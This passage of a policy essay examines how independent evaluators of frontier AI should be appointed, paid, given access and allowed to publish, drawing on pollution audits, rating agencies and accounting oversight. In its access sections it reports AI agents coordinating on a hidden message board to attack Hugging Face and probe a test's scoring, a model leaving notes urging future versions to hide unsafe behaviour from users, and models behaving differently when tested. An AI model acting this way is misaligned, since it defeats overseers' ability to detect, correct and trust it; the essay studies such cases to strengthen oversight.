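Developers choose the evaluator for most AI assessments today, and they will also choose the auditor for the audits that Illinois has made compulsory. Licensing evaluators keeps out unqualified firms and lets the government revoke the licenses of dishonest ones. But developers can still shop among the licensed firms, and independence rules such as those in California's AB 1405 do not prevent this, because they allow evaluators to accept ordinary fees from developers.

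A public agency has no clients to lose, but it can fail in other ways, such as through secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that under a White House framework for evaluating frontier models, the criteria, the companies covered and the reasons for each outcome would be secret, so outside scholars could not check the results. An agency short of staff may also hand the work to a company with interests of its own. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 the institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale AI's main business is selling training data to AI developers.

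The European Union has a partly public system. Its scientific panel, set up in June 2026, has 60 independent experts who can issue an alert about a model that presents a concrete risk across the Union, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An alert activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. The panel can therefore prompt an inquiry without a developer's invitation, but someone must still test the model.

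### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on appointing and paying evaluators comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because public inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report.

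Yet regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat between the old system (240 plants) and a new one (233). Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

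In the second year the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late that year the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare reports with measurements in both groups.

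Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors had apparently been making up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers reweighted the data to represent all the plants, the reduction was still 19 points.

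Some audit firms were hired by some plants and assigned to others during the same period. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the plants they were assigned to. Their qualifications were the same at both, so more rigorous certification would not have closed the gap.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research centre, gives the reduction as 28%. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

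The cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, where honest reports changed behaviour because the plants expected a severe penalty. The regulator rarely threatened a plant with closure or disconnected its utilities for readings less than 1.5 times the limit, but it did one or the other in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also reinforce one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can collect a higher fee without doing better work, and if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

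Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that plants pay a fixed price. Plants therefore pay for their own audits again, but they can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, although they believe every third-party audit market has the same conflict of interest. AI evaluation certainly has this conflict. Assigning evaluators and setting their fees in advance requires no scientific progress, and a government could begin with existing evaluators.

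The bonus for accuracy would be harder to copy. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same instruments and standard procedures, whereas AI evaluators have not agreed on how to set up their tests. An evaluator whose pay depended on agreeing with the back-checker would have an incentive to guess the back-checker's set-up. The bonus suits a tightly specified test that a second team can repeat, but it would be harmful in an open-ended search for dangers, where the most valuable finding may be one that nobody else has made.

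Random assignment also depends on having enough evaluators. Gujarat's regulator could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, the draw is between just two. An evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. A three-year term that the developer cannot shorten would preserve most of the evaluator's independence.

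The engineering colleges were a separate class of auditor that never competed for business from the plants in the study, so they had no rivals to discredit or clients to please. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute could do the same job for AI.

The biggest difference between the plants and AI developers is in enforcement. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their utilities disconnected at least once. AI developers face no comparable risk, so if only the reports improve, the public might learn more about dangerous models but developers might still release them.

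### Regulatory markets and the credit-rating agencies

Supporters of the licensed list think competition can improve evaluation if the government sets the terms. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who later served on California's expert panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government chooses an outcome, such as a minimum level of access to credit in banking. It then licenses several private regulators, who devise their own methods of achieving that outcome, and requires every company to buy services from one of them.

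Companies can switch between private regulators, which compete on cost and efficiency. The regulators are not supposed to compete on quality, because one that cannot show it achieves the required outcome loses its licence.

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, promotes a voluntary version that relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), as California's SB 813 does. A developer that passes would earn a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout on the idea, predicts a "race to the top" in which safety becomes a selling point. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* also predicts that a marketplace would reward rigour.

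In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects the opposite. He compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to grade bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give the top grade, a bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified these agencies, just as it would license IVOs. A strict agency would have lost market share at once, whereas lenient agencies were penalized only about a decade later, and never severely enough to threaten their survival. Scholl concludes that IVOs would apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and price. Customers might not correct this, because AI companies and their buyers would not suffer all the harm from a disaster.

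Research on rating agencies supports his point about the incentive. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency, where an internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

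Hadfield and Clark's answer is the outcome test, under which a regulator that let its clients do harm would lose its licence. How well this works depends on how soon the harm becomes visible. A government can count road accidents every year, but AI-assisted pandemics would be so rare that a strict evaluator and a careless one could have identical records until the first disaster. For such catastrophes, the government would have to judge the evaluators' work directly.

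*Both eyes open* (2023) suggests how to pay for that work. It uses game theory to model private regulators and AI companies that adapt to each other, with a government setting the regulators' incentives. In this model, a bounty for each unsafe company caught is a poor incentive, because companies adjust to how hard regulators are looking, which leaves regulators little reason to improve. The paper instead recommends "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The scheme assumes that the government can discover these misses and can make every company use a regulator, a power that a voluntary marketplace lacks.

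Scholl also considers random assignment, which was among the remedies discussed for rating agencies. He rejects it for IVOs because it would remove the competition meant to drive innovation. Random assignment would end competition for clients, but evaluators can compete for other things. The Gujarat auditors competed for an accuracy bonus after they could no longer influence which plants they audited. A public body could similarly assign more cases to evaluators whose findings hold up or who develop tests that others adopt. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices in Gujarat's old market, but this reward was too small to prevent 29% of readings from being false.

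Other safeguards deal with personal interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects private regulators to recruit from AI companies and suggests making staff sell their AI shares, barring recent industry employees from boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules are sensible, but a firm whose staff own no AI shares still wants its contract renewed. Scholl's objection is strong against any scheme that lets developers choose their evaluators and relies on later harm to expose the lenient ones, but much weaker against a scheme that combines assignment with back-checks.

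### Where the money comes from

In a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh call for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect a fee from AI companies and assign auditors to audits. They would rather have federal agencies supervise private auditors than do all the testing themselves, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the agencies' independence.

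The weak point is that the fee would be voluntary. A developer that drew a demanding auditor could stop paying, so the clearinghouse would have a financial reason to keep its largest contributors happy. A compulsory levy would avoid this. California's expert panel suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations too.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit manage a pooled fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Having a separate body manage the fund is meant to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. To qualify, assessors would need a record of adversarial testing and good internal security.

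For now, evaluators set their own rules about whose money to accept. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by Miles Brundage, accepts donations from employees, which were part of the $7.5 million it had raised at its launch,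 according to The Decoder.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on developers for resources. METR says it uses "significant free tokens", meaning that developers let it run their models without charge. It took no payment for investigating the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it used free credits that METR (2026) estimates were worth roughly $400,000. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that worked on the same investigation, also took no payment. The investigators had agreed on the investigation's scope with OpenAI.

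Free credits are less corrupting than cash because METR cannot spend them on salaries, but they still leave METR dependent on the company it is investigating, which could offer fewer next time. The Next Web also points out that the investigators used an OpenAI model to read the agents' messages. OpenAI was therefore the subject of the investigation, its funder and the supplier of its tool, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. A common fund could pay for computing at the normal price and let investigators use a competitor's model to read some of the messages.

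Salaries are a further cost. Barnes explained that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers who understand how the latest models work. Unless a common fund accounts for this, it could end up paying for independent evaluators who know too little to challenge a developer.

### How many cases to back-check

A back-check deters a dishonest evaluator only if she expects to lose more from it than she gains from the false clearance. The figures in this example are invented. A false clearance gains an evaluating firm $2 million in future business, losing its licence costs it $20 million, and a back-check detects half of all false clearances. If the supervisor back-checks a share q of cases, the firm's expected loss from one false clearance is

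q × 0.5 × $20 million = q × $10 million.

This exceeds the $2 million gain when q is more than 20%. In general, the share must be greater than the gain divided by the product of the detection rate and the penalty. Changing one figure at a time shows what the answer depends on:

| Change to the example | Share of cases the supervisor must back-check |
|---|---|
| None | More than 20% |
| Back-checks detect a quarter of false clearances | More than 40% |
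| The supervisor withdraws the licence in only half of detected cases | More than 40% |
| Random assignment reduces the gain to $500,000 | More than 5% |
| The penalty is a $745,000 fine | Even 100% is not enough |

According to Scholl, the fine in the last row is what the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, had to pay. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The same problem could arise in AI if only two or three evaluators can test for a particular danger, because a supervisor will hesitate to remove one of them. Training more evaluators would therefore make the threat of losing a licence more credible.

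The calculation also treats each false clearance separately, although a firm can lose its licence only once. A firm that gives five false clearances before any back-check reports its result gains $10 million. If the supervisor back-checks 20% of cases, the firm has about a 41% chance of being caught, so its expected loss is only $8.2 million. The supervisor would need to back-check about 26% of cases to deter it. Fast back-checks help because the firm can lose its licence before it gives all five false clearances.

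Honest firms need protection from mistaken back-checks. If 5% of back-checks wrongly contradict a sound judgement, a firm with 20 cases and four back-checks a year has about a 19% chance of at least one wrong contradiction. If a firm could lose its licence for that alone, few good evaluators would stay in the field. A contradiction should therefore start an inquiry that distinguishes error from misconduct, as in any other disciplinary case.

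### Inspecting the auditors

Auditors of American public companies are one example of verifiers who are regularly inspected. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. A compulsory fee, paid mostly by public companies, funds it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

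PCAOB inspectors review selected audits to check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. The board reported that firms lacked it in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so poor audits are less common overall than these rates suggest. A poorly supported opinion can also still be correct. But investors could not have learned of these failures from the audit opinions, because well-supported and poorly supported opinions look much the same.

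Inspection works only if the firm does not know which cases the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and improved those files in advance. Some of the lists came through former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training tests. A supervisor of AI evaluators will recruit from the same small profession that it inspects, so it will have to guard its list of back-checks at least as carefully as an audit regulator does.

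A licensed verifier missed a fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) for years. European manufacturers of medical devices choose and pay a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has designated to check them. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, which approved its quality system and inspected it regularly. PIP filled many of its breast implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

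PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, but PIP's purchase records could have exposed the deception, because the company bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. An AI auditor who reviews a developer's risk procedures by appointment could miss a similar substitution, for example if the developer tests one version of a model and sells another.

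The European Union has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, and to test samples from production or the market. Manufacturers still choose and pay the body that visits them.

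## What evaluators must be able to see and publish

TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to examine PIP's purchase records. The more common problem for AI evaluators is that they want to see records that the developer does not have to show them. An evaluator can only draw conclusions from what she can see, and her contract with the developer may limit which of those conclusions she can publish.

### From the public product to a desk in the office

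If an evaluator has only the access that Larkmoor's customers have, she can check a claim about the product's behaviour, such as that it refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. But she can't tell how much the model would help someone who got past the refusals, or who stole the model and removed them.

She needs a version without the safeguards for that. METR (2026) received one, which it calls "railfree", when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a task. An evaluator with a version like this and the biology tasks could test Larkmoor's figure of 14%. She still could not confirm that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether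 models work against their developers, found that models may act differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Training records and internal logs show what a model did when no evaluator was watching. UA.News also reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone testing only the finished model might never find these instructions. At Larkmoor, the logs would let an evaluator check whether the company had reported its only test run or the most favourable of ten. The evaluator could not tell from the logs why a manager chose that run, or whether the logs were complete.

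Employees can fill some of those gaps. An engineer may remember a test that nobody wrote up, or confirm that the safety team agreed to a change in the scoring. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "help you find your blind spots". But interviews cannot establish what will be true next month, because Larkmoor could change its model the day after the evaluator leaves.

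An evaluator who stays inside the company can check that customers are still using the model she tested. Changes around a model, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can make an old finding misleading even though the model itself is the same. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift". But she still can't rule out deliberate deception, such as a training run on computers missing from the records she receives.

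### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

| Level | Time and typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months on one system; several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated testing; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment |
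| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months; samples of logs, records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties |
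| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several independently selected teams; unannounced inspections; verification of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. AAL-3 would satisfy most readers of an audit, but Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for very sceptical readers with a great deal at stake, such as the United States and China if each had to verify that the other was keeping an AI safety agreement.

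They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

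An AAL-1 audit would probably have caught Larkmoor's March figure, because turning on the tools customers already have doesn't require sophisticated techniques. It would probably have missed that the committee approved a release after engineers had started it. An AAL-2 auditor examining that release could compare the committee's records with the engineers' accounts.

The levels assume that an audit becomes longer, broader and deeper at the same time, but actual contracts can extend one of these without the others. For example, a developer can let an evaluator study one training run in great detail and show her nothing else. Her findings may then be poor evidence about the company, even if they are excellent evidence about that run.

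### What internal records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example of what internal records can add. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked rather than stealing the answers.

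Testing a single finished model could have shown that it was good at hacking, but it would not have revealed the board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the July incident supports its argument.

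The investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, initially had two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days, Mother Jones reports. If the three of them had spent eight hours a day just reading, they would have had to read about eight messages a minute to get through them all. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

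One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A person can check the number of messages with a simple program, but somebody has to infer the aims of the agents being studied by reading what they wrote, so errors about aims matter more. An access agreement therefore has to provide enough time and staff as well as the records.

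### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four outside assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. OpenAI said it would give the assessors some of the resources its own researchers have, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

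| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, reasoning records, flagged behaviour, some researchers | Agreed claims, models and periods only; six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
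| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended | Selected models, test results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without published detail | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

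These assessments are useful, and no law required OpenAI to allow them. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's work is closer to the contractor role that the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

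Critics compared the agreements with Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on Slack. Apollo may speak only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The blogger thezvi welcomed the assessments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but pointed out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

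OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Apollo has access to training data and to records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which is more than AAL-1 requires, so OpenAI can be right about the depth of that access. OpenAI's critics can still be right about the breadth, because AAL-2 also calls for governance records and interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams, which Apollo's assignment does not include.

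"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, since a large company does not show every employee everything. METR gave a better one in October, when it asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that two of the assessors have since confirmed part of the criticism. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to answer some of its four questions, one of which concerns the use of models throughout the company.

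Anthropic's September pledge did cover compliance with the company's own safety commitments. But a pledge is weaker evidence than an evaluator's own account of the terms, so the broader promise doesn't show that Anthropic's evaluators can see more than OpenAI's. A fair comparison would look at which messages the evaluators can read, whether employees can approach them privately, and who can cut material from their reports.

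### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration.

The researchers say they were worried about OpenAI retreating from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed the company. Korbak later called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

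OpenAI's account is about what the researchers did with information, while the researchers' account is about what the company was willing to show outsiders. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by helping an evaluator, and the rule can also be too strict. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would have to know what the three shared, who received it and whether the investigators' agreement already allowed them to see it.

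Whatever the answer is, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists mishandling restricted data and taking internal information out of the company as misconduct. These are ordinary rules for a company with valuable secrets. AIWI, a group that urges AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, judged the policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). But an employee talking to an outside evaluator needs to know whether answering a particular question would count as mishandling data.

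### Terms for an access agreement

Developers have good reasons for some limits on access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and wants training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) protected. This works for a narrow claim such as Larkmoor's 14%, because an evaluator does not need the design of Larkmoor's next model to check it.

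It works less well for an open-ended search, because nobody can list the relevant records in advance. Nobody drafting an agreement before July, for example, would have thought to include an unauthorised message board. An agreement should therefore set the questions, let the evaluator follow the evidence, and require the developer to give a written reason for refusing any request.

Apollo has part of this protection. According to UA.News, OpenAI has agreed not to conceal data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or for security or intellectual property reasons. Apollo can't easily tell why material it hasn't seen was withheld. An independent arbitrator allowed to read the disputed material could decide whether the stated reason applies.

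Developers should tell evaluators about major training runs and launches early enough for them to do useful work, and evaluators should be able to request records or interviews at short notice. Developers can fairly object that sudden requests disrupt work and that visitors need supervision. A fixed response time, such as two working days for existing records, would allow for both concerns without giving developers weeks to clean up their records.

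Developers have a strong case for seeing a report before publication when it describes a weakness that attackers could use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days to do this. With AI models, that delay could keep a finding from the public until after a launch, so evaluators should be free to state at once that they have an unresolved finding, even if they have to leave out the details.

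A developer can review an evaluator's report without having the power to approve it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. A communications team is well placed to protect the company's reputation, but that doesn't justify withholding a safety finding. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter instead calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. The developer could then correct errors and request the removal of specific secrets, but the evaluator would decide on the conclusions.

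OpenAI's redaction terms for outside evaluators have improved. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system in July and August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the public summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had removed. Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It also bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency".

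One restriction in that agreement could still hide a serious finding. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, which is fair to the company. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days, and no log survives. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not tell readers that the system had been off.

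The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models is harder to defend. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep unreleased models secret, but outsiders have no other way to learn how those models behave, and the July attack took place during internal testing. Transluce could publish its findings without naming the model or describing how OpenAI built it.

Disputes over redaction would matter less if someone with legal authority received the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to company boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive them and could inspect the audit itself. Developers may fear that a government office will leak a report or that a regulator will use a candid one against them. To reduce the risk of leaks, officials could read the most sensitive pages on the developer's premises. Using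 reports against developers is partly the purpose of regulation, although an honest report of a problem should count in the developer's favour.

AI companies have real security reasons for secrecy. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Some outside cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards, so the evaluator's own systems have to contain a more dangerous model than the public can use. CNA reports that AI companies also worry about embedded evaluators taking secrets to competitors.

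Developers can reduce these risks without hiding the evidence. In the summer review, OpenAI staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. This protects secrets well, but an escort should not listen to interviews. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure test environments that prevent leaks and keep the developer from watching or influencing the tests. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It used secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden while a program works on it. Banning evaluators from taking a job at a rival for some months after the assignment would also help protect competitors' secrets.

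Privacy justifies some limits on evaluators' access to logs and messages, which may contain customers' conversations or employees' personal affairs. AAL-3 calls for access to internal communications related to safety and security, so it would not require a developer to share every private message. Larkmoor could give evaluators access to the channels where staff discuss tests, incidents and launches. For customer data too sensitive to share directly, Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-generated summaries. Given the Hugging Face investigators' experience with AI analysis, evaluators should be able to check a sample of those summaries against the originals.

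Employees who talk to evaluators need the clearest protection because they risk their jobs. An agreement could permit any employee to privately answer an evaluator's questions within its scope, and forbid the developer from punishing anyone for doing so in good faith. The developer could still keep a short list of subjects, such as model weights or customers' secrets, that employees may discuss only in a secure room. If the developer suspected an employee of breaking the rules, an independent reviewer could examine what the employee had shared before the developer dismissed anyone.

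## Testing a developer's own declaration of compliance

Suppose Larkmoor's March announcement included the sentence "We followed our safety framework." Even an evaluator with good access to the company can't test that sentence as a whole, because it covers dozens of decisions by different people. Larkmoor could defend it as broadly true even if some of those decisions didn't follow the framework. The evaluator first has to split it into claims specific enough to be shown false.

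### From one statement to many claims

The evaluator works out what must have happened if Larkmoor kept each rule in the framework. The 20% limit on the biology tasks alone produces five claims.

| Claim that could be false | Evidence it would leave | Where she gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor tested the same version that customers use | A fingerprint of each model file, which is a short code that changes if the file does | The computers that ran the test and the ones that serve customers |
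| Staff ran every task, with the tools customers have | The settings and log for each task | The test system |
| Larkmoor reported every run, not just the lowest score | A list of all jobs that used the model | The system that allocates computers, or the cloud provider's bills |
| The model solved fewer than 20% of the tasks | The model's raw answers | The test system, then a fresh run |
| Staff finished the test before the release | Dates and times | The test log and the launch order |

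Splitting the declaration into separate claims also shows how easily a careful company can make an error. If a declaration contains 12 unrelated claims and each has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98^12, or about 78%. More than one in five such declarations would contain at least one false claim.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this method on eight promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, with wording taken from the original text. One promise about research on societal risks became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. The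 researchers named ambiguous wording as a core source of their disagreements. Even a narrow question can be vague, since "steps to protect children" could refer to many different measures.

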